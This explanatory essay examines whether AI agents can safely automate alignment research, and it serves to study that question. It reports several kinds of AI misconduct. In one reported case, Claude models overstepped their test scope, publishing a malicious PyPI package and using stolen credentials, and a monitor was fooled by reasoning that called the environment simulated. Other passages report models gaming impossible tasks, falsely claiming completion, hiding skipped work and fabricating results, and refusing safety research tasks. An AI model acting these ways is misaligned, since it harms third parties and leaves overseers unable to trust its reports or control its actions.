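The 26% covers AI research in general. For alignment, it also matters whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data may not capture this. Anthropic reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so these shares don't directly measure effort.

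OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure shows how much work people give to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

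OpenAI found that, over the previous six months, more than half of successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with uncertain outcomes. Fuzzy tasks are presumably more likely to have uncertain outcomes, so the success rates are less informative about the kind of work that alignment most needs.

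These sources agree fairly well about which tasks agents can do. Agents are good at writing code, running experiments, searching the literature and fixing research software. Several OpenAI teams report falling attendance at their office hours for researchers with technical problems, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents have also become good at reproducing published results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that success rates on a benchmark that gives a model a paper's code and data rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later.

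Agents can do longer, well-defined tasks with some help. They are bad at judging whether a project is good enough and at starting again when it isn't.

Choosing the next step in a project seems to fall in between. gentic.news reports that, in Anthropic's tests on research sessions, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That looks like progress in research judgement, but the agents in the Kirgis study also chose many sensible next steps. Their problem was that they kept taking them in an unpromising direction.

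### Does more automation mean faster research?

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about four. Yet in its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

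Both could be right, because if people still do half the work at their old speed, research as a whole can't go more than twice as fast, however quick the agents are. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate that AI makes engineering about 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the case about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had cited a staff survey, and METR's objections included the sample size and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

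The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that a runaway acceleration is close. He estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, his reasons are that OpenAI's data show agents automating only short pieces of the research process, that each gain in capability adds less extra speed, and that AI progress shows no sign of accelerating yet.

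In a more recent report, which Noahpinion also discusses, METR disputes the last point. After studying Anthropic's internal data, METR concluded that progress had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which does not mean that AI did 80% of the research. METR relied on Anthropic's own capability index and on data that are not public, so outsiders can't easily check the result. This problem is common. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary" releases by companies.

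Automated alignment research could be useful even if Naam is right, because it doesn't require a self-sustaining loop. His point that agents can manage only short pieces of a project still matters, because this research requires them to manage more.

### Theorems and machine-checked proofs

Theoretical research is a special case because a computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, provided the theorem and proof are written in a formal language such as Lean. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Manuscripts without a Lean proof still need expert checking, and OpenAI has said they could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

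The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, thinks AI research is surprisingly similar to the kind of mathematics AI now does well, because both reward enormous persistence. He points to an AI system that reportedly took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

The agents in the Kirgis study were persistent too, but they got much less useful feedback. Lean shows which step of a proof failed. An agent that gets a "weak reject" with a long list of complaints doesn't learn which complaint is fatal, or whether the whole approach is wrong.

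Some alignment theory consists of theorems, and agents may soon be very good at proving them. But a proof checker such as Lean verifies only that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions, not that the definitions capture what people care about or that the assumptions hold for real networks. For example, an agent might define deception as stating something that contradicts a fact stored in the network, then prove that some training method never produces a deceptive model. Lean could accept the proof even though the model misleads people by leaving things out. The theorem might also assume that training covers every situation the model will meet, which is never true in practice.

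### Agents that audit other models

Auditing, the search for bad behaviour or hidden goals in a model, is probably the part of alignment research that developers have automated most. It suits agents well because they can hold thousands of conversations with a model, and a person can often confirm a finding by reading one transcript.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested three agents on models with planted flaws. The first had to work out a model's hidden goal without a description of it, and succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. The second received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it, and 88% of its tests could tell a flawed model from a normal one. The third tried many different conversations to see how the model behaved, and found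 seven of ten planted behaviours. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that agents do much better when told what to look for.

Later that year Anthropic released Petri, the tool that Chen and colleagues used to audit their trained models. Petri made such audits easier to run because a researcher only has to describe a scenario in ordinary language. Anthropic also uses automated checks on its own agents. In August 2026, around 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time. One monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person.

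In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

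Anthropic admitted in September that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Earlier audits had found milder forms of the same behaviour, such as reckless persistence and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. But Anthropic had never run a test using a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope.

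Weak tests affected which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained two versions, and only one included some early training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it, which the company now considers a mistake. Researchers later built a test for biased reasoning, scored from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a comparison model with more alignment training averaged about 2.8.

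Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could also build a simulation of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It is hard to know how worrying the 30% is, because a model may recognise that an AI is writing the simulated humans' messages and correctly conclude that nobody will get hurt.

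Agents helped to search for other incidents, with mixed results. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan's first stage flagged. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. People could not have read so many transcripts, but finding four known cases again is limited evidence about how many unknown ones the scan would miss.

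Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution, because in another of the incidents the monitor would probably have missed the attack if the model's written reasoning had not identified the harm.

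## Can people tell whether an AI's alignment research is right?

Anthropic discovered the gap in its audits because Claude attacked real companies, and an attack leaves traces that investigators can look for. A mistake in alignment research may leave none until somebody relies on it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such mistakes could defeat the plan of having each agent align the next, even if no agent ever schemes. They say the research could produce a convincing case for deploying a badly misaligned system, and careful reviewers could find nothing wrong with it. Their May 2026 paper reports no experiments of its own, so its conclusions depend heavily on its premises.

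### From test results to a safety assessment

Whoever writes a safety assessment has to judge what each test result implies about alignment. For example, if a model answers 99% of a set of trick questions honestly, how likely is it to be honest about its own errors during months of research?

Someone also has to combine many results into one estimate. Each result is uncertain, and the uncertainties are correlated because the experiments share methods and assumptions, copies of the same agent ran them, and the same people reviewed them. The combined estimate can therefore be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound and states its own uncertainty honestly.

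Both tasks are fuzzy, but the argument depends on the stronger premise that people are systematically bad at judging the results. The evidence for this is mostly historical. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that does not exist. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. This shows that experts can share a mistake for decades, but it is weaker evidence that they would be wrong about the judgements a safety assessment requires.

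Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing their ideas. Psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, has been worse at correcting itself. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment is in a worse position than either, because people may discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after deploying a misaligned system, when it could be too late to correct the mistake.

That applies only to systems capable of doing irreversible harm. The attacks by Claude models were real failures that Anthropic survived and learned from, so trial and error still works to some extent, but it may stop working as systems become more capable. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models'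 intentions are often explicit in their written reasoning.

The last premise is that agents trained on human judgements with blind spots will learn to make mistakes that fall within them. Reviewers with the same blind spots will then approve the work.

One reply to the paper, from the field that verifies robots and other physical AI systems, is that part of this problem is easier to solve than it looks. Engineers in that field list the ways situations can differ, measure which combinations their tests have covered, and keep looking for differences they missed. Such a list might have revealed the gap in Anthropic's audits before the attacks did. But the reply acknowledges that nobody can prove such a list is complete, and that wide coverage doesn't make a test relevant to alignment. It also doesn't address how to combine connected evidence.

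### Why an agent's mistakes may be harder to find

Human researchers make mistakes too, so Bowkis and colleagues need reasons to think that agents' mistakes will be harder to catch. They give five.

The most important problem is optimisation pressure. Suppose an agent makes 100 kinds of mistake and reviewers can recognise 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' judgements might remove most of the 90, which would make the agent's research much better. But nearly all the remaining mistakes would be of the ten kinds the reviewers can't recognise, so their approval would be much weaker evidence that a paper was right. Human researchers also learn to please reviewers, but reviews don't directly adjust their brains the way training adjusts an agent.

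Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer could easily fix this once she noticed it. She may not notice subtler leaks, because models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people miss. The scored experiments offer some support for this concern, since the researchers in the April study predicted none of the ways their agents would game the score.

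Agents may also be too similar to catch each other's mistakes. When a human researcher misreads a result, a colleague with different training may notice, but a thousand copies of one agent share the same weights and may all misread it in the same way. Using agents from different developers would presumably help, though they too learn from much of the same text.

Agents also produce far more research than people do, so there are more mistakes in total, less time to review each paper, and more evidence in which connections can go unnoticed.

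Finally, the solution to aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow. An agent might use concepts that no human has, or rely on a pattern it has learned from an enormous amount of data and can't explain. This is the most speculative of the five reasons, and it applies mainly to agents much more capable than today's.

Current models make many errors. On impossible coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But evaluators could count those claims because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. They therefore have much better evidence that agents make errors than that people will miss them. This is perhaps unavoidable, because errors that everyone misses can't be counted.

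The problem would get worse if agents began to design the measures of success. In the April study, agents tried to raise a score called "performance gap recovered", which people had invented. If an agent invented the next such score and it had a hidden flaw, every agent that tried to raise that score would build on the flaw.

### Ten tests with a shared assumption

A simple calculation shows why connected evidence is so dangerous. Suppose a developer runs ten tests for misalignment, and each one misses a misaligned model 30% of the time. Aligned models always pass. Before the tests, the developer thinks the model is as likely to be misaligned as not. If m is the chance that a misaligned model passes every test, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model which has passed is nevertheless misaligned:

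P(misaligned | passes all) = 0.5m / (0.5m + 0.5) = m / (m + 1)

If the tests are independent, m is 0.3^10, or about 0.000006. A model that passes all ten then has roughly a 1 in 170,000 chance of being misaligned, and most developers would deploy it.

Now suppose all ten tests rely on one assumption, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the assumption is wrong, a misaligned model passes all ten tests; otherwise the tests work as before. So m is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3^10, or about 0.1, and the chance that the model is misaligned is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. A developer who treated the tests as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 15,000.

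| Tests passed | Chance of misalignment, independent tests | Chance of misalignment, shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 27% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 9.3% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

With the shared assumption, the last seven tests reduce the risk by only two percentage points, and ninety more of the same kind would still leave it at about 9%. An experiment that halved the chance of the assumption being wrong would nearly halve the risk. But the 10% chance that the assumption is wrong is a judgement, and the ten results don't help us estimate it, because the model would pass whether it was aligned or the assumption was wrong.

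Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like humans. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers may be wrong. Other connections are harder to find. Several papers can depend on one another as a group even if no two of them do, so comparing them in pairs would not reveal this. Connections can also appear suddenly. For example, ten papers might all assume that a model can't deliberately steer its own training, and all become wrong at once when a new model learns to do it.

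One reply to the paper is that people won't be this credulous. They will know that AI-written research contains errors even if they can't find them, so they will give it less weight. On this view, millions of AI-written papers might change researchers' minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would, and wasted effort would be a bigger problem than false confidence.

That is plausible, and it would make automation less useful rather than catastrophic. But giving each paper less weight doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. If a cautious developer doubled the assumed miss rate of every test to 60% but still treated the tests as independent, the estimated risk would be about 0.6%, when the real risk was 9%. The developer would have to discount the evidence as a whole and would need some idea of how much.

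Another reply compares the problem to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts priced bundles of loans with models that estimated how likely the loans were to default together, using data from years when house prices had only risen. Testing the models on held-back data would not have exposed this flaw, because that data would have come from the same years. By analogy, automated research needs people or agents who question how everyone has framed the problem and have some reason to do so.

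Engineers can account for known connections. In a Bayesian belief network, for instance, they draw a diagram of which evidence depends on which assumptions and attach probabilities. This would give the right answer in the ten-test example if someone had included the shared assumption in the diagram.

A developer could also have an agent select a few key papers so that people have less to combine, but then the developer has to trust the selection. Bowkis and colleagues instead suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. People could check these studies more carefully than the full body of research. But the score doesn't measure whether the original conclusions are right, so a mistake that ran through all the original research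 could be carried into the new studies.

### Is checking easier than producing?

The optimistic case starts from Leike's claim, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (December 2022), that evaluation is easier than generation. A person can check a completed sudoku in a minute, and a shopper can tell a good phone from a bad one without being able to build either. Leike's plan also needs only a modestly capable system, so people would not have to check work far beyond their own level, at least at first.

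The principle has exceptions. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike points out that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. He maintains that academic research isn't an exception.

He has also asked how much easier it is to evaluate work than to produce it without feedback from the real world. A programmer who reviews code usually runs it. If she could only read it, reviewing it might not be much easier than writing it. Assessing the safety of a very capable system is somewhat like reviewing code that nobody may run until they have approved it.

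The principle could also be true without helping much. If checking a paper took 90% of the work of writing it, checking would be easier, but people still couldn't keep up with thousands of agents. The evidence so far is more encouraging. Checking was quick in the April study, and the experts who graded the agents' two open-ended papers found serious flaws in both. But those experts had already spent months on the same questions, and few reviewers of automated research would have that advantage.

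Omissions are the hardest problems to check for. If an agent says that a paper has overlooked a possible explanation, a researcher can judge whether that explanation matters, but she has very little to check if the agent says that the paper has overlooked nothing. An agent that tends to flatter its users might well say this even when an explanation is missing, and the researcher would then have to generate the explanation herself.

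A person checking an agent's research would have capable AI assistants, so a fair comparison between producing research and checking it should include their help. Judging by the AI reviewer in the open-ended experiment, such assistants already help find flaws but are less helpful in deciding which flaws matter.

### Which kinds of research people can judge

Some alignment research is much easier to judge than the rest, so a general principle about evaluation is of limited use. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people can evaluate it.

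He calls the easiest kind "number go up". A researcher tries to improve a clear measure, such as how well a model predicts the next word, and everyone can see whether she has succeeded. A lot of capabilities research is like this, and so is the alignment work in the scored experiments.

In what Carlsmith calls normal science, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Biologists and physicists have a good record of making these judgments, even though they can't reduce them to a single number. Carlsmith attributes this record to scientists' ability to test an interpretation with further experiments and to check mathematical arguments by formal methods. He counts much of alignment research as normal science. For example, researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code became misaligned in other ways too, and anyone who doubts their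 explanation can test its other predictions.

Experiments on AI models also have advantages over experiments in biology. Researchers can examine every number in the network, change one and see what happens, and run the experiment as fast as their computers allow. Carlsmith is therefore reasonably optimistic about automating this part of alignment research.

He is more worried about conceptual research, where people can't test ideas by experiment or formal methods and have to rely on thinking and arguing. His main examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future, and he notes that people in these fields still disagree about a great deal. In alignment, he includes early proposals for overseeing superhuman systems and analyses of threats that don't yet exist. He classifies research by how people can evaluate it, not by how much thought went into it. Relativity was a huge conceptual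 advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test it.

A critic of the essay objects that ordinary experiments also depend on conceptual work. Suppose two experiments measure how quickly nerve cells reabsorb a signalling chemical. One gives about 1 millisecond and the other about 10, and other scientists replicate both results. One experiment may have measured something else, such as how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, and repeating the experiments would never reveal this. Carlsmith's definition allows for the example, because scientists can test the explanation once somebody suggests it. But evaluating ideas well doesn't guarantee that researchers will think of the important ones.

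Carlsmith expects that building a safe superintelligence will require a lot of conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that the first agent able to do alignment research as well as the best human experts won't require major conceptual advances. If so, developers could automate experimental work first, use huge amounts of it to improve how people judge conceptual work, and then automate conceptual work too.

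Carlsmith is closer to Bowkis and colleagues than his optimism suggests. He agrees that a safety assessment is partly a conceptual project, because people have to fit many kinds of evidence together and can't look up the answer. They disagree mainly about how much this matters early on. Carlsmith thinks people may be able to do enough of this work themselves for the first such agent. Bowkis and colleagues think that even routine experiments involve judgements about relevance and shared assumptions, so errors can enter well before anyone writes the assessment.

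Another reason for hope is that alignment researchers aren't the only people with this problem. Companies also want agents that can do biology or devise business strategies, so they have strong commercial reasons to get better at evaluating work that has no simple score. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* makes the related argument that safety research is not drastically different from other research. Carlsmith only partly accepts this. If a flattering agent misleads a company about a training run, the company loses some time and money and tries again, but a flawed safety assessment might not allow a second attempt. Better evaluation methods might also arrive too late, once agents are much more capable and more likely to scheme.

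Some supporters of automated alignment hope for more than a better safety assessment. One, replying to Bowkis and colleagues, imagines agents building an entire theory of intelligence from the ground up, with new concepts and mathematics, and compressing centuries of human work into years. The supporter suggests that the paper's criticisms don't apply to this kind of research, but they probably apply at least as strongly. As with any machine-checked proof, people would still have to do what Carlsmith calls conceptual research to judge whether the definitions described real systems, and here the concepts would be unfamiliar too.

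### Training on easier tasks

If people can't reliably judge an agent's work on a task, developers can train it on related tasks that people can judge and hope the training generalises. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because those predictions are easy to score. The agent might learn what makes models honest or dishonest, and then design better experiments.

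The weakness is that the agent learns to predict the tests. If the tests measure honesty poorly, so will its experiments, and the developers can't check this directly because they can't judge the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that training on more tasks with clear right answers will be enough. Supporters of this approach point out that models have become good at writing, a fuzzy task, but people can tell good writing from bad, so developers could train models directly on human preferences.

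Carlsmith suggests studying generalisation by experiment. If people can judge answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that a model trained on the first two levels would do well on level 3. He notes that a scheming model could fake good results.

The method has a problem even with honest models. A model might learn to give correct answers or answers that look correct to people. On levels 1 and 2, where people judge well, these are the same answers, so the experiment can't show which the model has learned. The answers would differ only on level 3, where people can't see the difference.

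Weak-to-strong experiments avoid part of this problem because the weak teacher's labels are often wrong and the researchers have a separate set of right answers. This makes the April study some of the more relevant recent evidence. However, its methods carried over unevenly to new tasks, and the agents developed them with the help of a server that held the right answers, which a developer would not have for a task that nobody can judge.

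To rely on generalisation, developers would therefore need either a theory good enough to predict how models generalise or a better way of judging the final task. Bowkis and colleagues are less worried that a model will perform worse in real use than in training, since developers can keep training it on the work it encounters there.

### Debate and recursive reward modelling

Scalable oversight aims to improve the judgement itself. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the AI Security Institute paper, proposed one such method, debate, in 2018 with Christiano and Dario Amodei. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Suppose one system defends a 500-line proof and the other claims that line 340 is wrong. The judge only has to follow the argument about that line. If the argument for a false answer always contains a bad step, and the opponent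 can win by pointing it out, people might be able to judge arguments they couldn't check alone.

In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues also proposed in 2018, people first train AI assistants on tasks they can judge. They then use the assistants to help them judge a harder task, and train a more capable system on those judgements. That system can help them judge something harder still. A researcher judging a safety assessment, for example, might have one assistant check the statistics, another search the transcripts for counterexamples and a third look for published results that the assessment omits.

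Both methods divide a hard judgement into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible. For example, one of the smaller questions might be how much an experiment on a model with a deliberately planted flaw reveals about whether the next agent is scheming. Experts may still disagree about this narrower question, and if the judge gets it badly wrong, the whole assessment may be wrong too. Dividing the task still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody yet knows how far that is true of alignment research.

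Recombining the answers is a separate difficulty. A proof is correct if every step is correct, so the judge can put the steps back together. An assessment consists of probabilities. In the ten-test example, a judge could evaluate every test correctly, multiply the results and still be wrong by a factor of 15,000 because the tests share an assumption. A good debater might point out that assumption, which is an advantage of debate over a checklist. The judge would then have to decide whether the assumption had a 10% or a 1% chance of being wrong, and the debaters would presumably argue for whichever figure helped them.

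In that earlier talk, Leike said nobody really knew how well the proposals for scalable oversight would work, and he wanted to build prototypes to find out. In 2025, Carlsmith still considered it an open question how far they could go. He doubts that a large team of ordinary crowd workers could judge new research in string theory, even if they divided up the work and listened to AI systems debating it. Physicists might have the same trouble judging superhuman string theory. But he thinks work at the level of the best human experts should be substantially easier to judge, and he believes the first automated researchers don't need to do better than that.

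Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. propose similar experiments to test whether people can judge alignment research. Researchers could take a question that only specialists can judge, then measure how much debate or AI assistance helps non-specialists reach the specialists' answer. They could use recent results that the AI agents haven't seen in training. They could also hide mistakes in research papers or philosophical arguments and count how many the reviewers find.

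These experiments could show which methods fail, and a method that can't help a physicist judge a neighbouring field is unlikely to help anyone judge a superintelligence. A success would be harder to interpret, because the researchers can score the reviewers only when somebody already knows the right answer, and they can hide only the kinds of mistake that a person or an agent has thought of.

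## Must an AI be aligned before it can help with alignment?

When people can't fully check an agent's research, they have to rely partly on the agent itself. This leads to an old objection to automating alignment research, which is that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and an AI weak enough to be safe couldn't solve it. Its best-known proponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If he is right, developers need an aligned AI before they can use AI to solve alignment.

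In his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky argues this about any use of AI to prevent a catastrophe. He denies that a weak, safe system could do anything powerful enough. He also denies that a powerful system could produce a plan good enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. Applied to alignment research, the argument has three premises:

1. An AI has to be very capable to make a decisive contribution to alignment.
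2. Any AI that capable could cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned.
3. People can't make its work safe to use by checking it.

Leike responds to the premise about checking by claiming that evaluation is easier than generation. Other replies concern how capable an AI must be to be useful, and how dangerous that capability would make it.

### How capable does the helper have to be?

Carlsmith compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could work out everything themselves, or they could first build an AI that matches the best human experts at alignment research and have it help with the rest. He argues that if people could succeed alone, they could also succeed with the AI's help, because a human-level researcher is no harder to align than a superintelligence. The AI's help might also let people succeed where they would fail alone. Carlsmith used to ask how hard alignment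 would be for people alone, but now thinks this was the wrong question.

The comparison shows that using the helper makes success no less feasible in principle, but it won't reassure someone who thinks both routes fail. Carlsmith accepts that human-level research might not be enough, however much is done. In that case, he says, people could choose not to build superintelligence, or try to enhance human researchers, for example by emulating a human brain on a computer.

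An AI that only matches human experts might still be dangerous, since a developer could run a huge number of copies. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do alignment research as well as the best experts. He notes that a rogue AI would probably have to solve the alignment problem for itself eventually, presumably to control its own successors. If Carlsmith is right, AIs that can do useful alignment research should arrive no later than dangerous ones. But both could arrive at the same time, as Yudkowsky's argument implies.

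One critic thinks dangerous AIs could come before ones that can help with alignment. He suggests that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would probably be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith grants that this is possible but doesn't treat it as the central case.

How dangerous an AI is also depends on what its developers let it do. Leike's original proposal didn't require open internet access, and an agent that only reads transcripts and suggests experiments has few ways to cause harm, so people can use it without trusting it with anything else. Such limits work less well for the agents the plan eventually needs, which have to do every part of a researcher's job, including judging whether all the pieces form a workable plan. When a reader raised this problem, Carlsmith replied that his argument changes little if the AIs have to make and follow long-term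 plans.

Developers can also start assessing their systems before the systems are strong enough to do irreversible harm. The chain from one agent to the next depends on this, because people have to establish for themselves that agent 0 isn't scheming. Christiano thinks it would take no conceptually surprising change to get from a model that hacks into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for a better score to one that tries to take over the US government. That suggests developers can study an early form of the problem now. But he wouldn't bet that the failures of current methods will show people how to fix them.

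Yudkowsky's argument therefore works better as a warning than as a proof. It assumes that useful research ability and dangerous ability will arrive together, but nobody has shown either that they must or that there will be a comfortable gap between them.

### When could people hand the work over?

Carlsmith distinguishes the point when an AI matches human experts from what he calls hand-off, when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Before hand-off, agents could work continuously while people reviewed the results and intervened only when they found a problem. This would provide some protection without delaying every experiment.

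Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, considered the later step in a February 2025 post called "How might we safely pass the buck to AI?" His case depends on two main conditions. The agents must be at least as capable of the remaining safety work as the people they replace, and people must have good reason to trust them with it. That trust could come from evidence that the agents are aligned and will stay aligned until they finish, or from safeguards that they couldn't get around even if they were misaligned.

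Capability is the easier condition to test, because it only requires comparing agents with people. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the code, notes and meeting records from a completed research project and seeing how well they continue it compared with human researchers. They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast correlated events, which safety assessments require. Today's agents would probably fail some of these tests, judging by the two rejected papers in the Kirgis study. If later agents passed, developers would have decent evidence about the kinds of research tested, but much less about the unsolved problems that developers want to hand over.

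An agent's trustworthiness is harder to test than the safeguards on it. A test can show that an agent is untrustworthy, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence, because the agent may recognise the test and behave differently elsewhere. The agents would also have to stay trustworthy through a long project in which they may train or design their successors. Developers can test the safeguards by having people and AIs try to defeat them, but those attempts show only what today's attackers can do, and after a full hand-off AIs would presumably run the safeguards too.

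Developers also have to compare handing over with continuing to supervise. If a competitor is about to build a more dangerous system, handing over to imperfect agents might be better than continuing slow human research. For the same reason, a developer might be tempted to hand over before either condition holds.

### Are present models honest colleagues?

Carlsmith points out that researchers judging a colleague's work can often draw on good evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research and not just to impress them. They have less evidence of this kind about an AI, so the AI's honesty about its own work matters a great deal.

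*I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* (2026) reproduces results from Anthropic's published report on its tests of the model. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time by default and 12.5% of the time when instructed not to. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also cheated 45% of the time by default, but with the same instructions their rates fell only to 25% and 37.5%. The newer model was better at following an instruction to be honest, but was no more honest by default. A researcher who gave that instruction would still have to expect cheating about one time in eight on such tasks.

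Another is GPT-5.5's 29% rate of falsely claiming to have finished such a task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found this rate, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. Apollo found no deceptive actions on its other tests of covert behaviour, so the 29% shouldn't be read as a general rate of lying. But in 22.1% of samples, GPT-5.5 showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test, which makes its good behaviour on the other tests harder to interpret.

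Tests on ordinary work found much lower rates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports on OpenAI's tests of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. In about 1 in 400 tasks, the model did something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. One of OpenAI's examples was making up research results. At that rate, a research programme that ran 10,000 such tasks would have about 25 serious incidents to find. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card also reports that the model goes beyond what users intend more often than GPT-5.5 did.

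Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 calls the model's honesty when working as an agent "markedly improved" and says it leaves flawed code unreported much less often than any earlier model. It also gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers, two involving fabrication and three in which the model ignored a correction. Because the examples were selected, they show that the problem remains but not how common it is.

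Models can also fail to help with safety research by refusing, though a refusal is at least easy to notice. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to assist with 33% of simulated safety research tasks, down from 88% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*.

### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt gives a more detailed account of working with these models in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), published by Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. He describes models that skip parts of a task, claim to have finished, and list everything they did in a way that hides what they left out. When he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published paper and run further tests, it often skipped substantial parts of the project and didn't mention this in its report. The missing parts were usually the harder ones, where a failure would have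 been obvious.

When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't, though it hadn't reported this before he asked. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell clear, obviously intentional lies. He suspects that training rewards them for appearing to succeed on tasks that are hard to grade, and that the misleading reports come from habits learned this way, aided by motivated reasoning, rather than from a plan to deceive.

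Having another copy of the model review the work helps less than one might hope. The reviewer sometimes accepts a misleading write-up, even when it is told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Greenblatt also found that a reviewer's rating could be surprisingly weakly related to real progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated accomplished less but looked better. This is a serious problem for a plan in which agents do most of both the research and the checking.

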